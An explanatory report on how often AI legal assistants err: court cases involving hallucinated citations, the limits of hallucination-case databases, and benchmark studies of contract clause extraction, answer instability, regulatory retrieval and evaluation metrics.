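The Polish contractor Exdrog lost a public contract because of invented tax rulings. It had submitted the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million), to maintain roads in the Małopolska province, according to Notes from Poland (2025). The roads authority chose the bid after Exdrog justified its low price in a 280-page explanation partly generated by AI. Rival bidders appealed. Their key evidence was a certificate from the national tax information service confirming that the rulings did not exist, according to *Success before the National Appeals Chamber in the AI case* by Lynx Legal, a law firm on the winning side. The chamber, which hears disputes over public tenders, ordered Exdrog's exclusion even though it considered the false information an oversight rather than deliberate fraud, according to WBJ's *KIO orders Exdrog to exclude misleading AI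 report from tender* (2025).

An Indian tax officer demanded 27.91 crore rupees (279.1 million) from the company KMG Wires, relying on three court decisions that "do not exist at all", according to Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*. The officer issued the assessment in March 2025, and the Bombay High Court overturned it on 6 October in *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025). The court sent the matter back to the tax authority and said that officials must cross-check AI output, according to PTI's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws*.

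### What the lists of cases count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve AI hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), it listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. The total had been 206 in July 2025, when Charlotin told NPR (2025) he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

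In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Demir also mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In the April 2026 appeal over a brief prepared with CoCounsel, the lawyer had left the checking to "staff". LLRX quotes the court's holding that this fell short of his obligations.

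Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The Deloitte report and the MyCity chatbot would not qualify because no court ruled on them, and neither would an internal memo with the same mistakes.

Other lists count cases differently. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A month earlier, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases, but that is a running total for the whole UK and includes suspected cases. The Bureau's count also covers other misuse of AI, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's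 Copilot for a victim statement that would make a judge "weep".

On 10 October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database were from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). American lawyers may make more of these errors, but the United States also has many lawsuits, and its court documents may be easier to find.

### Why the lists give no error rate

A count of failures doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI or what share of the errors courts notice. The table below shows two hypothetical situations that would produce the same number of listed cases.

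| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI in a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Filings with a false citation | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of these that courts notice and record | 10% | 50% |
| Cases on the list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True error rate | 1% | 0.02% |

The error rate in the first situation is fifty times that in the second, and the list alone cannot show which situation is closer to the truth. Charlotin's total grew more than tenfold in fifteen months, but it could have risen even if each tool was becoming more accurate, because lawyers were also using AI more and judges had learned what to look for.

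A list also doesn't reliably show how common each type of error is in practice. Judges can detect fake cases more easily than misused real ones, so the true share of misused authorities may be higher than 42%. Omissions are even harder to detect and almost never appear on a list.

The counts also do not measure harm. Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win "despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits". The KMG Wires assessment and a wrong quotation in a minor motion would each count as one case in such a database.

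Errors are most likely to go unnoticed in work that no outsider reads. In the Pinsent Masons, Deloitte, Exdrog and KMG Wires cases, the person who found the error knew the subject well or stood to lose money. Contested lawsuits usually involve such a person. Even so, a US court warned that citation errors in them could "persist undetected" if the parties did not flag them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Judge Mullen considered the court especially vulnerable in applications like the one from Pinsent Masons, because no opposing party is there to point out a mistake.

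Most questions about contracts and compliance involve no opposing party or judge who might catch a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a bank that it need not report an outage. The bank files nothing, and the regulator may never find out that a report was due. If an assistant misses a renewal clause, the buyer will eventually get an invoice, but may blame a missed diary entry and pay. Even if someone traces the error to the assistant, the company has little reason to publish it. Few such cases appear in public lists, but this is weak evidence that they are rare.

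A company can count how often its staff use an assistant, so its own records could give better figures, but usage counts alone are not enough to make an accuracy rate reliable. The city agency that ran the MyCity chatbot, for example, claimed over 95% accuracy. The New York City Comptroller found that the agency had divided by the number of prompts recorded with responses, not the number of questions asked. With questions asked as the denominator, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Both calculations also relied on the agency's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

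User ratings were even less informative. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 rated the answer with a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback, while the agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is about 2.3%, so both figures probably count much the same complaints but divide them by different totals. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and a shopkeeper who believed the wrong answer that he could refuse cash had no reason to click thumbs down.

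To estimate how often an assistant is wrong, a company would have to randomly sample its answers, including those nobody complained about, and have someone who knows the law check each one against the contract or rule.

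## Errors in answers about contracts

Researchers can measure error rates using contracts in which people have already marked the right answers. Several studies use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which contains 510 commercial contracts from public filings with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training searched each contract for 41 types of clause, such as governing law, renewal terms and caps on liability, and marked the exact words of any they found. Experienced lawyers supervised them.

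An assistant that answers questions about these contracts can miss a clause that is there (an omission) or report one that isn't (a hallucination). It can also change its answer when the user rephrases the question. These errors may not be visible in a single accuracy score.

### Missed clauses and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested their 19 models on CUAD's test set, which has 41 questions, one per clause type, for each of 102 contracts. That makes 4,182 questions, although their paper gives 4,128. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted 1,244 questions with a relevant clause and 2,938 without one.

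The strict scoring in *ContractEval* counts a clause quoted without its last few words as missed, just like one the model never found. Quoting extra text does not lower F1, as long as the answer contains the marked words. To separate complete misses from partial ones, Liu and colleagues also report how often each model answered "no related clause" when the contract had one.

This false "no related clause" rate must be a share of the questions that have a related clause, although the paper describes it as a proportion of "test cases", which could mean all the questions. Only 29.7% of the questions have a related clause, so a share of all the questions could not reach the 30.6% reported for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B.

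The table compares two of the models. The first two rows are published figures. The other rows follow from the published F1 and F2 scores and Tekin's counts, assuming that the scores were calculated over all the questions pooled together.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.641 | 0.497 |
| Clauses wrongly reported as absent | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| Clauses quoted in full (recall) | 69% | 71% |
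| Clauses answered with an incomplete or wrong passage | 23% | 28% |
| Questions with no clause where the model offered one anyway | 20% | 48% |
| Precision | 60% | 38% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini quoted about the same share of clauses in full, and Gemini's clearly lower F1 score comes almost entirely from false alarms. An average contract in the test set has 12 of the 41 clause types. On such a contract, GPT-4.1 would wrongly report about one clause as absent and raise about six false alarms. Gemini would raise about 14 false alarms but would wrongly report a clause as absent only once in every seven or eight contracts.

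Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini would give a reviewer about 11 more false alarms to read for each false "no related clause" answer avoided. The extra reading is well worth it for a lawyer checking whether a company's main contracts let customers leave after a takeover, but it may not be for a purchasing team that sorts thousands of routine agreements, especially if people stop reading the alarms. A low miss rate alone is also weak evidence that a model performs well. The small model Gemma 3 4B never wrongly answered "no related clause", but its F1 was 0.188 because it offered text in most cases where the contract had no such clause.

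In both columns, incomplete or wrong passages far outnumber false reports of absence. Their harm depends on what is missing. A reader who sees most of a clause can find the rest in the contract, whereas one who sees "no related clause" has no reason to look. However, a passage that stops just before an exception may look complete.

The strict scoring may also explain the study's surprising finding that models usually became less correct when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, the F1 of Qwen3 14B fell from 0.473 to 0.387. Yet a lawyer might prefer the answers it gave with reasoning, because it wrongly reported fewer clauses as absent (11.7% instead of 17.4%) and its quotations overlapped slightly more with the marked text. The model was probably quoting more selectively and so covering the whole marked passage less often.

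The models in that study date from mid-2025. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four other models, two of them newer, on all 510 CUAD contracts. It ran each model three times and collected almost 250,000 answers in total.

| Model | Present clauses reported as absent | Absent clauses reported as present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% |
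| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% |

The models that missed more clauses had higher accuracy, because most clause types are absent from most contracts. Llama 3.3 had the best accuracy of the four models but was the most likely to overlook a clause. It missed 52.8% of the clauses that depend on a number, such as caps on liability.

Yadav and Gurugubelli, who asked GPT-5.2 for all 41 clause types in one request, report a higher miss rate than *ContractEval*, which asked GPT-4.1 one question at a time. Because the methods differed, the higher rate does not show that newer models miss more.

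### How often "no such clause" is wrong

A miss rate of 7.1% does not mean that 7.1% of "no related clause" answers are wrong. It is a share of the contracts that have the clause, and a user who has just received the answer does not know whether theirs is one of them. The chance that the answer is wrong also depends on how common the clause is. If *p* is the share of contracts with the clause, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

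share of "no such clause" answers that are wrong = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The table applies GPT-4.1's overall rates (*m* = 7.1%, *f* = 20%) to 1,000 hypothetical contracts.

| Contracts with the clause | "No such clause", wrongly | "No such clause", rightly | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 760 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 21 | 560 | 4% |
| 800 | 57 | 160 | 26% |
| 950 | 67 | 40 | 63% |

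This assistant is almost always right when it reports that a contract lacks a rare clause. It is less reliable about common clauses: if 80% of the company's supply contracts have a renewal clause, about a quarter of its reports that one is missing are wrong. An experienced buyer who thinks "these contracts always renew" therefore has useful evidence against such a report and good reason to check it.

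Real miss rates vary widely by clause type, unlike the single rate in the example. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for governing law and the names of the parties, which almost every contract states in similar words. Its F1 was close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period to stop a renewal. Some of these clause types are rare, so a few wrong answers can sharply lower the score, and the strict scoring lowers it further. Even so, the buyer in the renewal example most needs to know the notice period, and an assistant with a good overall score could be nearly useless for that question.

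### The right clause with the wrong meaning

An assistant can find the right clause and still misreport its contents. Yadav and Gurugubelli used another language model to compare each clause that the four models found with the text that the annotators had marked. It rated 51% to 57% of the answers as mismatches. The mismatch rate was 65% to 74% for obligations and numbers, and 29% to 35% for dates and periods, which are usually short enough to copy.

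These percentages probably overstate how many answers would mislead a lawyer. The judging model had to fail any answer that left out or added a condition, and no lawyer checked its verdicts. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same overall mismatch rate, but GPT-5.2 was more likely to add a condition, while Qwen3-32B was more likely to drop one. For example, if a non-compete clause applies only within 50 miles, an answer that drops the limit makes the clause look much broader than it is.

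Yadav and Gurugubelli also tried a system in which several copies of one model challenged and defended each answer. On 120 contracts, the number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses whose contents were misstated barely changed, from 642 to 641. The copies could detect invented clauses, but they misread real clauses in the same way as the first copy.

Defined terms cause another kind of misreading. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the agreement defines elsewhere as the names listed in Exhibit A. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. Nothing in the reporting clause indicates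 that the word has a special meaning, so a careful reader of that clause alone could make the same mistake.

Missing definitions matter most for assistants that search a large set of contracts and read only the passages they retrieve. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on CUAD, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition. GPT-5.6-Terra answered an estimated 13.2% of 6,529 contract questions wrongly without the definition, and adding it corrected only about half of those errors. Some of the errors may instead be mistakes in the answer key, which a model drafted. When two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions, both accepted the key's answer on only 13.

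When a model does not have the clause that governs a question, it tends to assume the usual terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, and had six models choose the missing content from a set of options. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and in those five the hidden clause reversed the normal market or legal default. The test measured guessing rather than reading, but a user is also likely to get the conventional answer if a search misses the clause or the model overlooks it. This matters because people often review a contract to find out where it departs from convention.

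### Flaws planted in contracts

Noticing that something is wrong with a contract is harder than finding a named type of clause. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested this by planting flaws in contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, a collection of non-disclosure agreements. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite passages, sometimes in the role of a compliance officer or legal editor, and record what it changed and why. A Gemini model then discarded changes that did not create a meaningful contradiction. This produced about 7,500 altered contracts with almost 24,000 flaws.

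The flaws belong to the five types below. Each type has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, for a total of ten categories. The examples are hypothetical changes to the supply contract with the ninety-day notice period.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Ninety days' notice" becomes "reasonable notice" |
| Omission | The clause no longer gives the length of the renewal |
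| Misaligned terminology | "Customer" becomes "Client", which the contract does not define |
| Structural flaw | The clause refers to a schedule that does not exist |
| Inconsistency | One clause requires ninety days' notice and another thirty |

One study tested whether four models could detect discrepancies in a mixture of altered and original contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but its accuracy was only about 48%, roughly the same as random guessing. Its scores imply that it also reported a discrepancy in about 95% of the originals. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CUAD was lower, between 32% and 36% depending on the type of flaw.

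Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the originals are real contracts, which can contain vague wording and broken cross-references. The test counts any "yes" about an original as an error, so it may understate the models' accuracy. But an assistant that reports a problem in nearly every contract doesn't help anyone decide which ones a lawyer should read first.

The models also had to locate each flaw, explain it and name any law it conflicted with. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5. The explanations scored about 4 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. The tested models named the right law at most 14% of the time.

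*CLAUSE* is weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. It tested four models that were small or already ageing. The three people who checked a quarter of the planted flaws were specialists in language processing, not lawyers, although a legal expert had approved the categories.

A more recent result suggests that even a strong model leaves out much of what a full review should cover. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper about a model for Japanese law, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a client's situation and one clause proposed by the other side, and asked it to list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and redraft the clause. Its answers covered 48% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary. Opus graded its own answers, and the paper gives no score for a human lawyer, so the test doesn't show whether 48% is poor.

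### The same question in a different request

ContractNLI is better suited to studying whether answers change, because every question has the same three possible answers. Its test set pairs 123 non-disclosure agreements with 17 standard statements on matters such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information. Annotators judged that the contract supports the statement in 968 of the 2,091 pairs, contradicts it in 220 and does not mention it in 903.

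In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran nine language models and Jev, a decision model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, on the whole test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 83.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 82.4%, GPT-6-Astra 81.8% and Jev 77.4%. More expensive models were not reliably more accurate, since GPT-6-Astra cost about 68 times as much per contract as Gemini 3.5 Flash but scored lower.

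*Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) reports that a much smaller model from 2021 reached 86.9% accuracy after being retrained on ContractNLI's labelled examples, while the best of the ten recent open models in its main comparison reached 81.2% without such training. Part of the gap probably comes from the annotators' conventions, such as how directly a contract must address a point before it "supports" a statement. The 2021 model could learn these conventions from thousands of examples, while a general-purpose model has to infer them without that training. If so, a lawyer could defend some of the 17% to 18% of the leading models' answers that are marked wrong.

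Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the form of the request. They picked 30 of the contracts and one statement for each, then asked every model about each statement under four conditions.

| Condition | Statements the model sees | Answers it must give |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the chosen one | Only the chosen one |
| B | All 17 | Only the chosen one |
| C | All 17 | All 17, the chosen one first |
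| D | All 17 | All 17, the chosen one last |

The contract, the statement and the right answer are the same in every condition. The researchers ran each condition three times, which gave 12 answers per statement from each model. The conditions differ in ways that users introduce without thinking; for example, one lawyer asks a single question while another pastes in a checklist.

A model's answers often changed while its score stayed the same. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed 9 of 90 answers between conditions A and B. Four changes corrected an error, four introduced one, and one replaced a wrong answer with another, so the model was right 68 times in both conditions. GPT-5.6-Terra changed 7 of 90 answers between B and C and was right 75 times in each. Across the ten models and three comparisons, corrections and new errors partly or fully cancelled out in 22 of 30 cases.

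Accuracy did sometimes change with a statement's position in the list. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about the chosen statement last instead of first, it made 12 new errors and corrected two, and its accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. The test used only 30 contracts, so the true fall could be anywhere from 1 to 23 points. Still, a firm that runs long checklists through a cheap model has some reason to worry about the items at the bottom.

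Models can also answer the same request differently each time, so some of these changes may have been random. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with four of the models, comparing 12 identical requests in condition B with 12 requests spread over all four conditions. Sonnet gave the same answer every time for 29 of the 30 statements when the request was identical, but for only 23 when it varied. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 30 to 27) and GPT-5.6-Terra (from 24 to 22), and Jev stayed at 29. The form of the request clearly affected Sonnet's answers, at least. Sonnet's average accuracy was slightly higher when the request varied, even though it got fewer statements right all 12 times.

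A safeguard's effect can be hidden in the same way, when its corrections and new errors cancel out. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rechecks its own ContractNLI answers and changes those it judges to be wrong. In 800 runs on 100 contracts, the first version corrected 20.9% of the wrong answers and made 5.3% of the right ones wrong. Because there were about four times as many right answers as wrong ones, each figure comes to roughly 33 answers, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. A company that looked only at accuracy would think the system did nothing. A more cautious version corrected only 9.5% of the wrong answers but made just 0.9% of the right ones wrong, and accuracy rose to 81.4%.

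Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models the same 500 questions 20 times each, with identical wording and the models' randomness setting at zero. The questions were summaries of US appeals on which the judges had disagreed, not contract questions. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in either. A lawyer who asks such a close question only once and gets a confident answer therefore sees the argument for only one side.

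### When repeated answers agree

One remedy for varying answers is to ask several times and trust an answer that recurs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the other 93 contracts in the test set, again with one statement per contract, four models and 12 answers from each. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers the statements on which a model's answers differed, including a few where it failed to give a valid answer.

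| Model | Accuracy over all answers | Statements with 12 identical answers | Of these, right | Accuracy on the remaining statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75% | 84 | 80% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 77 | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80% | 72 | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 76 | 92% | 51% |

When a model gave the same answer all 12 times, that answer was still wrong in 8% to 20% of cases. Consistent answers were right only four to nine percentage points more often than the model's answers overall. Disagreement was far more informative, because answers that varied were right only about half the time, or a third of the time for Jev. Asking twice is therefore an easy way to find answers that need checking, but matching answers are not a good reason to skip the check.

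The samples are too small to rank the models with confidence. Sonnet's 92% is 70 statements out of 76, compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 96%. Jev's 80% is compatible with a true rate of 70% to 87%. The contracts are also all non-disclosure agreements, which are usually shorter and more uniform than the supply and licensing contracts in CUAD.

Majority voting did not help much either. On the 93 contracts, choosing the most common of three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. It also costs about three times as much as using a single answer. Voting can correct an error only if the model usually gets that statement right, but 42% of Sonnet's errors and 74% of Jev's were on statements where the model gave the same wrong answer all 12 times.

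The repeated errors fell unevenly across the three labels. Of the 17 statements that Jev got wrong every time, 13 were ones the contract did not mention. Jev was right on 60% of "not mentioned" statements and 92% of contradicted ones, while Sonnet was right on 85% and 66%. Jev's answers would therefore tend to include obligations or permissions that the contract does not contain, while Sonnet's would be more likely to miss that a contract forbids something. But only 13 of the 93 statements were contradicted, so a single contract changes the score on those statements by almost eight points.

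Wu and Xiao also found that wrong answers persisted when questions were repeated, in a different test that used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong when it had to answer without seeing the definitions. When the researchers asked each of those 229 questions ten more times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. Putting the definition in the prompt raised accuracy on the full set from 70% to 97%.

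Consulting a different model is better in principle, since it may not share the first one's weaknesses. But of the questions that both models answered and GPT-6-Astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 29%. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, so some questions are probably hard for many models, whether or not a missing definition is the reason. If the same is true of real contracts, a company that uses one assistant to check another will catch fewer errors than their separate accuracy rates suggest.

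## Errors in answers about regulations, and scores that miss them

The answer to a regulatory question may be spread across a statute, the detailed rules that implement it and a regulator's guidance, each of which can change separately. An assistant therefore has more ways to go wrong than it does with a single contract. Grading is harder too, and a bad answer can score about as high as a better one, or higher, on two of the measures that researchers use for regulatory answers.

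### What a complete answer needs

A complete answer identifies every provision that governs the question, uses the version in force on the relevant date, and includes any condition or exception that could change what the firm must do. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) adds that a provision's scope can depend on the part of the law that contains it. For example, a rule in a chapter on insurers may not itself mention insurers. If a search returns the rule without its chapter heading, the rule can appear to apply to a bank.

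The hypothetical wrong answers in the table are about the GDPR's rule on data breaches. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

| Error | Wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong article | Cites Article 34, which is about telling the people whose data leaked |
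| Wrong law | Cites another country's data protection act for the 72-hour limit |
| Superseded version | Relies on the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, and finds no such duty |
| Invented threshold | Limits the duty to breaches that affect at least 500 people |
| Dropped condition | Tells the firm to report every breach, however harmless |

These errors differ in how much harm they do. The firm that reports every breach wastes some of its own time and the regulator's, while the firm that believes in the 500-person threshold may break the law. The errors also differ in how easily a check can find them. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted similar errors in answers about EU financial rules, including an invented claim that an authority may exempt branches with fewer than 50 employees. The claim has no citation, so software that only checks citations would pass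 it.

### Wrong articles

An assistant's accuracy on a famous regulation may not predict its accuracy on an obscure one. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a law governs a given subject, such as transfers of data abroad. Half the questions were about the GDPR and half about Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which covers largely the same subjects in 43 articles. The models had no documents to consult, but they could reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

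| Model | Right article, GDPR | Right article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |

The models rarely answered "I don't know". Depending on the model, 60% to 77% of the answers to these questions about the Saudi law gave a wrong article. Asking in English instead of Arabic made no consistent difference, so the models probably did worse on the Saudi law because the GDPR appears far more often in their training data. Most rules that a compliance department handles are probably less famous than the GDPR, so a firm that tests an assistant only on the GDPR could easily overestimate its accuracy.

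The wrong article numbers were also plausible. When the Saudi law did answer a question but the models cited the wrong article, 40% of their citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. The models also cited some articles on many unrelated subjects. For example, they wrongly cited Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people about their data, 12 times.

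Other errors came from the structure of the law. The Saudi statute leaves some deadlines, including the one for reporting a data breach, to separate implementing regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the statute sets such a deadline, six of nine answers named an article. Two of four answers about Article 32 described its contents, although an amendment had repealed it. These counts are very small, and usage limits on the free models limited Alrajeh to 372 of 720 planned answers, 55 of them from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is much too large to be explained by the missing answers.

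### Rules that have changed

Companies often ask about past conduct, for instance when they audit last year's transactions, so an assistant needs to know both the current law and the law it replaced. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests this with 312 questions on six German statutes, including the income tax act and the fiscal code. The researchers wrote the questions with the help of a language model, and legal experts validated them.

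In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before then the objection needed a handwritten signature, so a model that relies on older training data would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection was invalid. A model can make the opposite mistake on another question, in which a police officer orders a blood test for a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but a change in August 2017 made such orders lawful, so a model that applies today's law gets the answer wrong.

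Without documents to consult, the models did badly on recent amendments. Web search helped only sometimes, and on questions about the past it tended to lead models to the newer version of the law. Prior and colleagues got better results with software that infers the date of the events from the question and searches only the provisions in force on that date. The models they tested on historical questions included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the weakness was not limited to small models. A language model graded the answers, but the researchers checked its grades against human experts' grades.

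Without a filter like this, retrieval can make an answer worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that an outdated document in the prompt can make a model switch to the old answer on questions it answers correctly from memory. Telling the model explicitly to follow the document made this more common. This is a problem for developers because an instruction to answer only from the supplied documents is a standard defence against hallucination. Filtering by date consistently reduced the problem when the documents had reliable dates, but those in a company's shared folder of regulatory guidance may not have them.

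### The provisions that a search misses

A search can also fail to return the right provision. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre with its own regulations. It used ObliQA, a dataset introduced in *RIRAG* (2024) that pairs questions with the passages that answer them. ADGM experts had reviewed 991 of the questions and judged that they would expect all 991 in practice.

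Deußer and colleagues started with LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text. They first hid most of the words in a claim and trained the model to fill them in using the passage that supports the claim. They then trained it to place each question's embedding close to that of its own passage and far from those of other passages. Finally, they combined its results with those of a keyword search, which is good at finding exact rule numbers and defined terms.

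The table shows Recall@10 for each version and for two alternatives. Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that the search ranks in its top ten results when it searches 13,705 passages from 40 documents.

| Search method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT, untrained for search | 0.256 |
| After training on hidden words | 0.495 |
| After training on embeddings | 0.732 |
| Combined with keyword search | 0.774 |
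| Keyword search alone (BM25) | 0.678 |
| General-purpose embedding model (E5-large-v2) | 0.758 |

A Recall@10 of 0.774 means that 22.6% of the relevant passages were not among the first ten search results. That is about 840 of the 3,733 pairs of a question and a relevant passage. The model that writes the answer never receives those passages, so it must leave the rule out or supply it from its training. Some relevant passages in the top ten may not reach the model either, because the software discards low-scoring results before it builds the prompt.

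The search is more likely to miss a needed provision when an answer depends on several. If it found each one independently with a probability of 0.774, it would find both of two provisions 60% of the time and all of three 46% of the time. ObliQA gives limited evidence on such questions because Deußer and colleagues had to discard 989 pairs from questions with several passages. They discarded these pairs because the published training and test sets shared documents, which could inflate the results.

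Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, measured how often a search finds every article that an answer needs. They used 12 documents on Korean government research funding and related taxes. The documents range from statutes to a practical manual and frequently refer to one another. Ju and Lee's system follows these cross-references. The table compares it with an ordinary embedding search on 231 questions, again counting only the first ten results.

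| What the question involves | Questions | All articles found, ordinary search | All articles found, Ju and Lee's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article and no conditions | 48 | 85% | 90% |
| Two or more articles, or a condition | 81 | 48% | 59% |
| Several documents, or at least four articles | 45 | 13% | 20% |
| A condition as well as, for example, several documents or a penalty | 57 | 5% | 11% |

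On the hardest questions, even the better system found every article in the answer key in only six of 57 cases. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because the key adds certain articles by fixed rules. For example, it includes a particular clause on prior approval for every question about exceptions, though a practitioner might not always need it. A language model also wrote most of the questions, basing them on 56 official ones. By contrast, on questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose rules are simpler, every method that Ju and Lee tried found at least 90% of the relevant passages. A vendor's high retrieval score on one rulebook is therefore weak evidence of how well its system will work on a rulebook with more layers.

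### High scores for vague answers

When a search finds the right passages, the answer still needs to be judged. *RIRAG* proposed doing this automatically with a score called RePASs, which compares an answer with the retrieved passages. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1.

Entailment measures support. For each sentence of the answer, a small language model estimates the probability that each sentence in the passages supports it. The software keeps the highest of these probabilities and averages them over the answer. Contradiction works the same way, using the probability that a passage sentence conflicts with the answer. For obligation coverage, another model picks out the sentences in the passages that impose a duty, and the software calculates what share of them the answer includes. The formula is

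RePASs = (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) ÷ 3.

Deußer and colleagues used it to test whether retrieval improved their answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the same questions with and without the retrieved passages, and scored both sets of answers against those passages.

| | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Contradiction | 0.189 | 0.081 |
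| Obligation coverage | 0.301 | 0.169 |
| RePASs | 0.668 | 0.657 |

With passages, the score is (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.669 (the published figure is 0.668 because of rounding). Without them, it is (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.657. A model with no access to the rulebook therefore scored almost as well as one given the relevant text. But when the researchers read the closed-book answers, they found plausible prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

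Retrieval raised obligation coverage by 0.132, but it also raised contradiction by 0.108, which cancelled most of the gain. Suppose a closed-book answer tells a fund manager that "firms must maintain adequate systems and controls and report significant matters promptly". Some sentence in the passages will probably support that, and none is likely to conflict with it. A useful answer might instead give a deadline of ten business days. If another retrieved passage sets a five-day deadline for a different kind of firm, the software may record a contradiction even though both statements are correct. The formula does not include citations. Because of the added 1, an answer that gets zero on all three parts still scores 0.333.

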